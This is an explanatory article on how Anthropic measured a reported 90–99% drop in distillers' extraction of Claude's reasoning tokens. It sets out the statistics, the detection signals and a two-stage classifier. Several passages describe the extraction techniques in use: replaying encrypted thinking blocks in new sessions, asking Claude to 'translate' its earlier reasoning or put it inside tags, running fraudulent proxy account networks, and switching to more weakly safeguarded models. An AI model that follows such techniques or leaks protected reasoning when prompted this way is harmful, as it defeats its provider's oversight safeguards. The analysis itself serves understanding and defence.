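# How Anthropic measured the 90–99% drop in distillation data harvesting from Claude

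## What is a distillation attack, and what did Anthropic report in October 2026?

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, announced that it had made Claude much harder to copy. The company wrote that early evidence suggested new defences had reduced "the amount of data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent". Distillers here are people or organisations that covertly collect a model's outputs in bulk and train another model on them. Anthropic calls such a campaign a distillation attack. The only original source for the figure is a post on Anthropic's website, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026).

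Distillers harvest the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quoted the company on the number of "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". Tokens are the small units of text that a language model reads and writes. According to 许's Chinese-language summary of the post, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), the new defences restrict access to that reasoning, block attempts to extract it and make repeated attempts more expensive. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts. It said these measures had cost it a meaningful amount of revenue, because distillers are paying customers and it had turned away trillions of tokens of their traffic. 许 reports that Anthropic said it published its methods to show other developers that defence is feasible and to press them to build their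 own. Otherwise, distillers who find Claude too difficult can move to a model with weaker protection.

### Teachers and students

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a developer wants a small, cheap model that can repair faulty computer programs. The developer sends ten thousand faulty programs to a large, expensive model and saves the repairs. The developer then trains the small model to predict each repair, token by token, from the faulty program. Training adjusts the small model's parameters to make the teacher's repair more probable. After enough examples, the student can often repair programs it was not trained on.

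Distillation is economically attractive because the developer pays for each of the teacher model's answers once and can reuse it indefinitely. A former Alibaba engineer described the appeal to Reuters in similar terms, in a story that AsiaOne ran as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for the story. One of the papers, from November 2024, describes distillation on a small scale. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with the smaller GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

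Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude, described distillation as a widely used and legitimate method. It gave the example of AI laboratories that distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, gives the company's fullest definition of a distillation attack. Under that definition, distillation is illicit when someone secretly extracts a model's capabilities on an industrial scale, without permission, to reproduce them in another model. Such campaigns usually rely on fraud. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so laboratories there generally send their requests through proxy services, which open thousands of accounts using false identities, fake or stolen credit cards and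 stolen access keys. Some laboratories also buy saved conversations from resellers, and those conversations can come from users who did not know they were being saved.

The definition is easy to apply to extreme cases. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, working through fraudulent accounts. The Shanghai project used about 5,000 answers from a different company's model and published its method in a paper. It seems to fall outside the definition on both size and secrecy, whether or not OpenAI's terms of service allowed it. Cases in between are harder to classify because Anthropic doesn't specify how many exchanges make a campaign industrial.

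### Claude's reasoning and the forms it takes

Most distillers access Claude through its API, either directly or through a proxy. The API lets a program send text to Claude and receive a reply without using a chat window, which makes it easy to send millions of requests and store every reply.

On a difficult request, Claude first works through the problem, trying approaches and catching mistakes, and then writes the final answer. The tokens it writes while working through the problem are called reasoning tokens. In the program-repair example, the final answer might be three corrected lines, while the reasoning might run to several pages on which parts of the program Claude suspected, what it ruled out and why. The corrected lines show a student model what a good repair looks like, and the reasoning gives it a worked example of how to find one. Distillers want the reasoning most, according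 to the October post. Anthropic gave the likely explanation in September: general reasoning ability drives a model's performance on nearly every task, so a distiller who captures it may gain well beyond the subjects of the harvested conversations.

Anthropic therefore does not show Claude's reasoning in full, and the same reasoning can exist in three forms. One is the full text Claude wrote, which a distiller hopes to obtain. Another is a summary that users can read, which gives the gist of how Claude reached its answer but leaves out most of the working. Anthropic says that this makes stolen transcripts less useful for training another model.

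The remaining form is the thinking block, an encrypted record of Claude's reasoning that the API returns with the answer. Developers cannot read it, but they need it for the many tasks that take several turns. For example, Claude may ask the developer's software to run a test, and the software sends the result in a new request. Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue, so the software includes the thinking block in that request, and Anthropic's systems make the full text available to the model again.

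A distiller cannot decrypt the block, but Claude can use its contents, so a distiller can try to get Claude to write them out. According to Anthropic, the Chinese laboratories Moonshot and DeepSeek did this by saving the encrypted block from one session and prompting Claude in a new session to turn it back into full reasoning. Another distiller asked Claude to "translate" its previous reasoning into various languages.

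### Why Anthropic objects

In the October post, Anthropic gives two reasons for its concern. The first is that distillation lets companies build models close to the best available, and those companies have released them without matching safeguards. People could use these models to do serious harm, and Anthropic singles out biology and cybersecurity.

Some of Claude's protection comes from classifiers, separate automated systems that screen requests and block the dangerous ones. A student model that learns from Claude's outputs does not acquire those systems. Anthropic also says its own research found that distillation from a frontier model can help a student reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either subject. The September report gives no figures for this effect, so its size is hard to judge. A distiller could add safeguards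 of its own, so the objection rests on how distillers have behaved so far, which is presumably why Anthropic wrote "in practice".

The second reason appears to be national security. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, a Chinese news item on the announcement, summarised Anthropic's warning as one about safety and national security. Anthropic had already argued in February that foreign laboratories could feed capabilities taken from American models into military, intelligence and surveillance systems.

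The October post describes distillation as a way to imitate leading models for a fraction of the time and cost, and as a method that has helped overseas laboratories keep pace with American ones. Anthropic competes with those overseas laboratories, so it also has a commercial interest in stopping distillation. That doesn't make its safety argument wrong, but it is a reason to test the argument on a specific case.

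### Zhipu and GLM-5.3

In the October post, Anthropic gives the example of Zhipu, a Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models while developing GLM-5.3, its latest model.

There is good evidence that GLM-5.3 is the kind of model the first reason describes. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete cyber exploits on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was testing a competitor's product, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation provides outside support for the finding on capability. In its own assessment, published on 17 September, it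 ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, meaning a model whose parameters anyone can download. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that the same capabilities can help defenders of computer systems.

The link to distillation depends on Anthropic's September report. Zhipu's researchers turned public datasets of software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak system. They needed a strong model to produce solutions. They tried Fable, Anthropic's top generally accessible model, but gave up after its cyber safeguards degraded their attacks. Anthropic says it then observed Zhipu employees switching to an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, and the leading model of another US laboratory, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The other laboratory's model was the main target, and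 Zhipu used Opus 4.6 primarily to grade that model's responses.

The example fits Anthropic's first reason well but is a poor match for a statistic about Claude, because the cyber skill Zhipu wanted came mostly from another laboratory's model. Claude's role was closer to grading solutions than to teaching the skill. Grades can be valuable in training because they tell the distiller which solutions to keep, but they don't reproduce Claude's reasoning. A fall in the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract therefore need not imply an equal fall in this kind of use. 杨 reports that Zhipu tried to distil capabilities from Claude during GLM-5.3's development but leaves out the other laboratory, which makes Claude look like the principal source.

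Anthropic says that in June 2026 Zhipu also rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts to extract reasoning directly from Claude Opus 4.8, and ran captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it up for training its GLM models. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in ten days at the cleaning stage alone. It does not estimate how much this campaign, or the later one aimed at cyber capabilities, contributed to what GLM-5.3 can do.

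### The dispute over legitimacy

Distillation is not illegal, and Reuters found that it is common well beyond China. Reuters also found that Beijing encourages the technique to make AI cheaper and easier to deploy in manufacturing, although the government documents it reviewed do not instruct companies to distil American models. Open research has used distillation too. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a commentary on Anthropic's February accusations, cites prominent early work on reasoning models that built on Google's Gemini.

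Existing restrictions on distillation are largely contractual. OpenAI's terms limit the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's prohibit training competing systems without permission. The US Commerce Department went further at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, warning Chinese regulators that some collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual property theft, according to people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters. The Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting on conduct that did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitments. AsiaOne attributes that account to a US official, and China's Cyberspace Administration did not respond to Reuters's request for comment.

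The two sides are partly talking about different things. The Chinese defence concerns the technique of distillation, which Anthropic also calls legitimate. Anthropic objects to the secrecy, the scale and the lack of permission, and a general defence of distillation does not justify using stolen credit cards. The complaint is weaker without the fraud. A laboratory that paid for an account in its own name and trained on Claude's answers would be breaking Anthropic's terms, but according to the US official, the Chengdu talks did not settle whether it would also be stealing.

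The US official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the operations of Chinese developers disputed that. They told Reuters that distillation had helped, but that the developers had also improved their algorithms, training data, engineering and model designs.

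## What fell by 90 to 99 percent, and why is the figure a range?

Anthropic has described what fell in three ways. The opening paragraph of the October post refers to "the amount of data harvested by distillers". A Reuters story that Deccan Chronicle ran quotes the company as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The post's page description, which search engines and social networks often show with a link, refers to Anthropic reducing "the rate of distillation" by more than 90 percent.

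The visible edits Anthropic made to the page in the days after publication were cosmetic. Between 12 and 17 October, it changed "99 percent" to "99%" in the opening paragraph and added a category and some topic labels, including "National security" and "Reasoning". The figure, its hedges and the page description stayed the same.

### The quantity behind the three wordings

"Data harvested" could cover almost anything a distiller saves, including final answers, the readable summaries of Claude's reasoning, and thinking blocks the distiller has not yet managed to open. Distillers seem to stockpile unopened blocks. *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic help page for developers, describes distillers moving "harvested transcripts" to new accounts after Anthropic bans the account that produced them. A distiller could therefore harvest a million blocks without extracting any reasoning, if Claude had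 not yet printed any of them out.

"Rate of distillation" is even less precise. Distillers train student models on their own computers, where Anthropic cannot measure anything, so the phrase probably refers to how fast distillers collect material. It could also mean the number of active campaigns or the share of extraction attempts that succeed.

The wording that Reuters quotes is the most specific, because it includes a unit (tokens), a kind of text (reasoning), an event (extraction) and a group of people (distillers). The other two phrases are most likely looser names for the same measurement, since the percentages agree and the two Chinese accounts of the announcement also describe the figure in terms of reasoning. So the best available definition of what fell is the number of tokens of Claude's reasoning that distillers extracted from Anthropic's systems. This presumably counts only reasoning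 they could read, because the API gives every developer the encrypted version.

That definition leaves open some choices about what to count. When a distiller asks Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language, Anthropic could count the tokens of the original or the translation. It could count a passage once or every time a distiller extracts it. It probably doesn't count the summaries, which any user can read without an attack. These choices change the two totals, but they should have a fairly small effect on the ratio between them if Anthropic applied the same rules before and after.

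More importantly, Anthropic can only count extraction by people it has identified as distillers, so both totals leave out any extraction it missed. *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026), an article for the trade site eSecurity Planet, usefully describes the reduction as one in "suspected" extraction.

Deccan Chronicle's subheading introduces a different confusion. It says the safeguards "sharply reduced extraction attempts" and then quotes the sentence about tokens, as though the two were the same. They can move separately, because the total is a product:

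tokens extracted = attempts × share of attempts that succeed × tokens per successful attempt

Anthropic's figure is compatible with distillers succeeding less often, making fewer attempts, or both. Suppose distillers make one million attempts, half of them succeed, and each success yields 2,000 tokens, for a total of one billion tokens. If the safeguards cut the success rate to 5 percent and distillers keep trying as often as before, the total falls by 90 percent, to 100 million. It falls by the same amount if the success rate stays at 50 percent but distillers make only 100,000 attempts, perhaps because Anthropic banned their accounts or because they found an easier target.

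### What the count leaves out

The most obvious omission from the count is final answers. A student model can learn from answers alone, as the program-repair student did, and Zhipu didn't need Claude's hidden reasoning when it used Opus 4.6 as a grader. If a distiller stopped collecting the reasoning and saved only the answers, its contribution to the count would drop to zero even though it kept training a model on Claude's answers.

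The number of requests or accounts could also rise while extracted tokens fall. According to 许, Anthropic shut down some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack. A distiller who loses accounts that quickly needs more of them to collect the same amount, so a successful defence might well increase the number of fraudulent accounts.

The count also excludes reasoning and answers that distillers take from other companies' models. If a laboratory moved its whole operation from Claude to a competitor's model, the count would show a 100 percent drop in that laboratory's harvest.

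The figure is an even less direct measure of how strong rival models are. It covers the tokens that distillers extract over some period, but a student model learns from everything its developer has saved so far. Suppose a distiller extracted one billion tokens a month for six months before the safeguards arrived, and 100 million a month afterwards. In the first month with safeguards, its harvest falls by 90 percent, but its collection still grows from 6 billion tokens to 6.1 billion. The safeguards slow the collection's growth without removing anything from it. The drop in new tokens still matters, because old reasoning presumably loses some of its value as newer Claude models overtake the ones that produced it.

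### Ten times and a hundred times

The percentage reduction comes from a short formula:

reduction = 1 − (after ÷ before)

The "before" figure is the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted in a period without the new defences, and the "after" figure is the number in a period with them. The two periods have to be equally long, or Anthropic has to convert both totals to a daily or weekly rate. Otherwise, two weeks of extraction would look small beside three months of it even if the rate hadn't changed.

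The residual (after ÷ before) is the share of the earlier harvest that still gets through. "Ten times lower" means a residual of 1/10, so the reduction is 1 − 1/10, or 90 percent. "A hundred times lower" means a reduction of 1 − 1/100, or 99 percent. The sentences about reasoning tokens and harvested data therefore make the same numerical claim. The Chinese accounts report the residual instead of the reduction. 杨 gives it as one tenth to one hundredth of the earlier number, and 许 gives it as 1 to 10 percent.

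A 90 percent drop leaves ten times as much text as a 99 percent drop. The table below shows the difference using an invented baseline of one billion tokens, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Reduction | Times lower | Tokens no longer extracted | Tokens still extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 900 million | 100 million |
| 95% | 20 | 950 million | 50 million |
| 98% | 50 | 980 million | 20 million |
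| 99% | 100 | 990 million | 10 million |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of tokens that Anthropic keeps from distillers rises by a tenth, while the number they still get falls by nine tenths. After a 90 percent drop, a distiller would need ten months to collect what used to take one month. After a 99 percent drop, it would need more than eight years.

The range also has no obvious midpoint. The average of 90 and 99 percent is 94.5 percent, a reduction of about 18 times that leaves 55 million of every billion tokens. But a 90 percent drop is a 10-fold reduction and a 99 percent drop is a 100-fold reduction, and the geometric mean of 10 and 100 is about 32. A 32-fold reduction is a drop of nearly 97 percent, which leaves about 32 million tokens.

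Some of the coverage gave only one end of the range. According to Abdullahi's headline, the defences cut extraction "by up to 99%". 杨's headline gives the same figure in Chinese, although 杨 includes the full range in the text. "Up to 99%" is true, but a reader who remembers only the 99 will think 1% of the extraction remained, when Anthropic's lower bound allows for 10%. Anthropic's own page description is more cautious and gives only the lower bound.

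The formula measures the change between two periods. Anthropic also credits that change to its new methods, which requires some idea of what distillers would have done without them. In February, Anthropic wrote that distillation campaigns were growing in intensity and sophistication. If extraction had been on course to double from one billion tokens to two billion, a drop to 100 million would be 95 percent below the expected total, and the before-and-after figure of 90 percent would understate the effect. The before-and-after figure would overstate the effect if some distillers were already winding down, for example because they had collected enough data for the model they were training.

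### "Early evidence" and "around"

By writing "early evidence suggests" in the post, Anthropic concedes that it had not watched the defences for long when it published. A short record is a particular weakness here because distillers respond to new defences. In its September report, Anthropic wrote that sophisticated threat actors continuously test its safeguards and try to get around them. A measurement from the first weeks of a new defence may come before distillers have found a way around it, in which case the remaining harvesting would grow later. The early weeks could also understate the eventual effect if some of the defences took time to reach every account.

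"Around" means that both ends of the range are approximate, and this matters far more at the top than at the bottom. Suppose Anthropic rounded each end to the nearest whole percent. Then "90" could be anything from 89.5 to 90.5, which is 9.5 to 10.5 times lower. But "99" could be anything from 98.5 to 99.5, which is 67 to 200 times lower, so "100 times lower" is less precise than it sounds. With the invented baseline, between 5 million and 15 million tokens would remain.

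Summaries of the claim don't reliably keep either hedge. Anthropic's page description states the reduction as an accomplished fact. The opening sentence of the Reuters story keeps "about" and attributes the claim to Anthropic, but doesn't mention that the evidence is early.

### Where the range could come from

Anthropic doesn't explain the range in the paragraph where it appears, and neither 许 nor 杨 reports an explanation. Anthropic also doesn't call the range a confidence interval there or give it a probability. The explanations that follow are therefore inferences.

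The simplest explanation for the range is that there is one total and Anthropic knows it only roughly. A 90 percent drop is a tenfold reduction and a 99 percent drop is a hundredfold one, and people tend to give bounds like these when they are sure of the order of magnitude and little else. Anthropic would have good reason to be unsure, because to count extracted reasoning it has to decide which accounts belong to distillers and which of Claude's replies contain reasoning that Claude should have kept hidden. Mistakes that hardly affect the earlier total can exceed the much smaller later one. In the invented example, a 90 percent reduction and a 99 percent reduction differ by 90 million tokens, only 9 percent of the baseline.

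Alternatively, Anthropic may have measured several campaigns or Claude models separately and found drops ranging from about 90 to about 99 percent. The defences don't cover all accounts equally. According to Anthropic's help page, the check on thinking blocks in Claude Opus 5.5 applies only to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. A distiller with older accounts would have met less resistance than one who had to open new ones.

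If the range is a spread of this kind, it doesn't determine the overall reduction, which depends on the size of each campaign. In an invented example, one campaign extracted 800 million tokens before the safeguards and another extracted 200 million. If the larger falls by 90 percent and the smaller by 99, 82 million tokens remain, an overall reduction of about 92 percent. With the percentages swapped, 28 million remain, a reduction of about 97 percent. Distillers can also choose which accounts and models to target, so over time they would probably shift towards those where extraction had fallen by only 90 percent.

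The range could also reflect change over time, since Anthropic added its defences in stages. For example, 许 reports that the company resumed charging for requests blocked by its safeguards on 24 September, eighteen days before the post. Extraction might have dropped by 90 percent after the early measures and by 99 percent once the rest were in place. It could equally have fallen by 99 percent at first and then partly recovered as distillers adapted. Extraction would now be at 1 percent of its original level in the first case and 10 percent in the second, so under this explanation the direction of change matters more than the range.

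A rough estimate of one total seems the most likely of these. It would explain why the range runs from a 10-fold to a 100-fold reduction, and the sentence Reuters quotes refers to a single "number of reasoning tokens" and doesn't mention separate campaigns, models or months. The evidence is thin, though. Anthropic could have published the same sentence if it had found a 12-fold reduction in one campaign and an 80-fold reduction in another, then rounded outwards.

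### The missing baseline

Anthropic does not say how many tokens were extracted before or after the 90 to 99 percent drop. 许's long summary repeats many of the post's other numbers but doesn't include a count either. Without one, an outsider cannot work out how much reasoning distillers still obtain, even if the percentage is accurate.

The amount that still gets through could be large. If distillers had been extracting a trillion tokens a month, a 99 percent reduction would still leave them 10 billion. Fairly small amounts of text can also be useful. Researchers in Shanghai who trained on answers from OpenAI's o1 selected about 5,000 of them. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens of reasoning (an invented figure), the set would total 10 million tokens, as much as a 99 percent reduction would leave from a baseline of one billion.

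Anthropic has published other large numbers about distillation, but they count exchanges or responses rather than reasoning tokens. In February it reported 16 million exchanges. In June it accused Alibaba-linked operators of taking 28 million responses, according to *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026), a report for the technology site eWeek. In September it gave a figure of 151 million exchanges for Alibaba-affiliated operators. Converting any of these to reasoning tokens requires knowing how much reasoning the operators extracted per exchange on average. The 28 million responses would contain 2.8 billion tokens of extracted reasoning at an average of 100 tokens each, or 140 billion at an average of 5,000. Many exchanges may have yielded none, since an operator who wants only answers, grades or tidied-up text has no need to extract reasoning.

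Even with a reliable conversion, adding up the campaigns in the September report would not give a total, because the report covers only a selection of cases. Anthropic describes them as the most notable and novel it had identified, and says they are not typical. They also date from between December 2025 and August 2026, which may not match the "before" period in the October figure.

According to 许's summary, Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of distillers' paid traffic. This is the number most likely to mislead readers, because using it as the baseline to conclude that distillers are now down to tens of billions of tokens involves several errors.

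The trillions are tokens that Anthropic refused to process, or that it would have sold if it had not closed the accounts. The baseline would have to be the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted before the defences existed. The two numbers may not even be of similar size.

The trillions also include paid traffic of every kind. Developers pay for the tokens Claude reads as well as the tokens it writes, and in a conversation of many turns the software resends the earlier messages each time. If a distiller submits a conversation of 50,000 tokens to make Claude print 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the reasoning is less than 4 percent of the traffic. Repetition inflates the number further if Anthropic counts every refused request. A distiller who submits the same conversation a hundred times and fails each time would then add 5 million tokens to the refused traffic and nothing to the extracted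 reasoning. It is unclear from 许's account whether Anthropic counts refusals that way or estimates what the banned accounts would have gone on to spend, and over what period the trillions accumulated.

The trillions support only the more modest conclusion that distillers wanted a lot from Claude and that Anthropic made a real sacrifice by refusing them. This makes it less likely that the defences exist mainly for show.

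For comparison, OpenAI has since published success rates from before and after a change of model, in a post of 20 November 2026 titled *Combatting adversarial distillation*. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's staff attacked their own models in an internal test, trying to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts. The attacks succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The reduction is therefore 1 − (0.2 ÷ 54.0), or 99.6 percent, which is a factor of 270. Because of rounding, the 0.2 percent could be a true success rate anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 percent, so the factor could be between 216 and 360.

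OpenAI's figure is the share of attempts that succeed in a test OpenAI designed. It is easier to check than Anthropic's figure, but it corresponds to only one of the three terms that are multiplied to give Anthropic's total. It doesn't measure how often real distillers attack OpenAI's models or how many tokens they obtain. Anthropic chose to report what real distillers do, which is more relevant but harder to measure.

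## How does Anthropic identify suspected distillation traffic?

To count the reasoning tokens that distillers extract, Anthropic has to judge whether a request tries to extract reasoning and whether the account behind it belongs to a distillation campaign. To accuse a laboratory in public, it also has to judge which company runs the campaign. Each judgement needs different evidence. If someone asks Claude to repeat its hidden reasoning in French, the wording may be enough to show the request's purpose, but not whether it came from a curious programmer or from one of 500 accounts making the same request. If all 500 accounts use one payment card, they are probably connected, but the card may not reveal which company is paying.

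The 90 to 99 percent figure depends on Anthropic correctly identifying the requests and accounts used for distillation, but not the company behind them. If Anthropic blamed the Chinese laboratory MiniMax for a campaign that Moonshot ran, the number of extracted tokens would stay the same.

### Patterns across accounts

The fullest public account of the signals is still the February post, where Anthropic says distillation traffic stands out by its massive volume in a few areas, its highly repetitive prompts and its close match to what an AI developer would want for training. Anthropic's sample prompt, which approximates ones it had seen, tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". Many real analysts might write something similar, so a single request may look harmless. It becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of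 thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

Repeated prompts alone are weak evidence of distillation, because legitimate businesses send them too. An insurer that uses Claude to sort a million claims will probably send the same instructions a million times, but it has no reason to hide behind hundreds of accounts. Anthropic therefore also looks for signs that one operator controls apparently separate accounts. In DeepSeek's case, it found identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It took these as signs of "load balancing", or spreading requests over many accounts so that more of them get through and no single account attracts attention.

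The number of requests per account can be a very poor guide to whether traffic is distillation. In September, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If Moonshot spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six requests a day, which is less than many ordinary users send. At its peak, Alibaba's operation ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, but a legitimate company with Claude built into its product could easily reach that number too.

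Anthropic said in February that it had built several classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems, along with tools for spotting coordination across large numbers of accounts. It didn't explain how the fingerprinting works. The term usually means recognising a user by habits, such as the timing of requests or the software that sends them, even after the user changes accounts.

Some of the classifiers look for attempts to make Claude write out a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning. This category is broader than the one in the October figure. For example, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine and write down the reasoning behind a finished answer. Claude would then write a new explanation, which could be useful for training but might not match its original reasoning tokens. Anthropic could reasonably call this distillation without counting it as extraction of reasoning tokens.

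### The February campaigns

In February, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three laboratories. MiniMax was responsible for about four fifths of the exchanges.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Published evidence of the company's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
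| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with software tools, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Multi-step coding and the use and coordination of software tools | Request metadata, infrastructure indicators, and timing that fitted its public product roadmap |

Anthropic compared the metadata of requests, which is the information sent with them apart from their text, such as when each was sent and by what software. It also compared IP addresses, which identify internet connections. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with "high confidence", but it didn't publish the addresses or the metadata, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

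The evidence against DeepSeek and Moonshot is the most specific, since it leads to individual people. Alone, it could still mislead, because a researcher at an AI laboratory might use Claude through a proxy for private work without the employer planning to copy Claude. The synchronised accounts make that explanation unlikely for DeepSeek. In Moonshot's case, Anthropic described hundreds of fraudulent accounts of several types, and said this variety made them harder to recognise as one operation.

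Without the metadata, the match with MiniMax's roadmap would be weak evidence, because AI companies release models so often that many campaigns would coincide with some company's launch. But Anthropic found this campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A distiller would want the newest capabilities, but ordinary customers also like to try new models.

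Caixin Global (2026) reported that the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had also jointly accused six Chinese developers of taking "billions of tokens" from American models, including versions of Claude, since at least late 2024. The six are the three laboratories from the February post, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai.

This is useful support but probably not independent of Anthropic, which said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities. The agencies seem to have had other sources too, because they named StepFun, which isn't one of the seven laboratories in Anthropic's September report, and omitted two that are, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

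### Why proxy networks make counting hard

Anthropic calls the proxy services' networks of fraudulent accounts "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one Anthropic bans. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The networks also spread their traffic between Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. Those companies presumably hold the billing records for their platforms, so Anthropic may find it harder to notice when accounts there share a payment card.

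Suppose a proxy network sends Claude a million requests in a week. A laboratory collecting training data sent 200,000 of them, and the other 800,000 came from people who want to use Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Counting all the requests would overstate the laboratory's number by a factor of five, while counting only those that look like distillation would miss any that resemble ordinary work. Anthropic didn't explain in February how it had separated the two kinds of traffic to arrive at its count of 16 million exchanges.

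Sometimes the same request is both ordinary use and distillation. According to the September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and collected exchanges for training. The customer might have only wanted help with a program. The same is true of resold conversations, which SenseTime bought from data vendors. A classifier that reads only the customer's request can't detect this, because whether the request is used for distillation depends on what someone later does with Claude's reply.

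Anthropic therefore also examines metadata for signs that an account belongs to a proxy network. Identifying the network doesn't show which laboratory is using it, because some of the accounts that served Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

It can also be hard to tell what a proxy service is for. Anthropic says MiniMax set one up through a shell company to hide its involvement, and that the service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to harvest conversations. The choice of models is fairly weak evidence, though the hidden ownership is harder to explain innocently. Customers in China can get Chinese models without a proxy, so a purely commercial reseller might also offer only American ones.

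### The two-stage classifier

Anthropic also announced a two-stage classifier in October. 许 reports that Anthropic uses it on several recent Claude models and that it has blocked new kinds of extraction attempts, including requests for Claude's earlier reasoning in another language or inside specified tags. Neither 许 nor 杨 explains what each stage does.

Anthropic has described a two-stage design in another safeguard. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic defends Claude against jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model past its safety rules. A classifier that examined both sides of a conversation cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests by human attackers, but it increased the computing power required by 50 percent. Anthropic then added a first classifier that uses less computing power to screen every exchange and pass anything suspicious to a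 more accurate one that uses more. Since the first stage doesn't refuse exchanges, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

The distillation classifier may well work the same way, because Anthropic again has to find a small proportion of attacks in an enormous amount of traffic. But "two-stage" would also fit a system that checks the request before Claude answers and then checks the answer for leaked reasoning.

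### What a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent means

Both 许 and 杨 give the classifier's false-positive rate as less than 0.1 percent, which normally means that the classifier wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests. The share of its flags that are wrong could be higher than 0.1 percent.

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 of 10 million requests are extraction attempts. The classifier catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of legitimate requests.

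| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction attempts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Legitimate requests | 9,990 | 9,980,010 | 9,990,000 |
| All requests | 18,990 | 9,981,010 | 10,000,000 |

More than half of the flagged requests are legitimate. The classifier rarely flags a legitimate request, but legitimate requests outnumber extraction attempts 999 to 1.

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common extraction attempts are. If 1 million of the 10 million requests were extraction attempts, the same classifier would catch 900,000 of them and wrongly flag 9,000 legitimate requests, so about 99 percent of its flags would be right. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01 percent would also help, producing 999 mistaken flags and 9,000 correct ones in the original example. Without knowing the proportion of extraction attempts in Claude's traffic, nobody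 can tell from a false-positive rate "below 0.1 percent" whether most flags are right.

If the classifier does follow the jailbreak design, its two stages could produce the figures in the table. The first stage, which uses little compute, would flag 5 percent of legitimate requests, or 499,500, along with 9,500 of the 10,000 attempts. Of those 509,000 requests, the second stage would clear all but 9,990 of the legitimate ones and confirm 9,000 of the attempts. Anthropic would then run the more compute-intensive classifier on only about 5 percent of the traffic, but the first stage would miss 500 attempts and the second another 500.

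According to 许, Anthropic also uses the 0.1 percent threshold in billing, charging for a blocked request only if the safeguard that blocked it has a false-positive rate below that level. This may be why Anthropic gives an upper limit instead of an exact rate. It also means that customers still pay for requests the classifier wrongly blocks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

A single flag that is as likely wrong as right is a poor reason to ban someone, but Anthropic can look at many flags from the same account. In the example, a legitimate account that sends 1,000 requests should expect one false flag. If the errors are independent, it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of receiving ten or more. An account that sends 1,000 extraction attempts should expect about 900 flags, so the two accounts are easy to tell apart.

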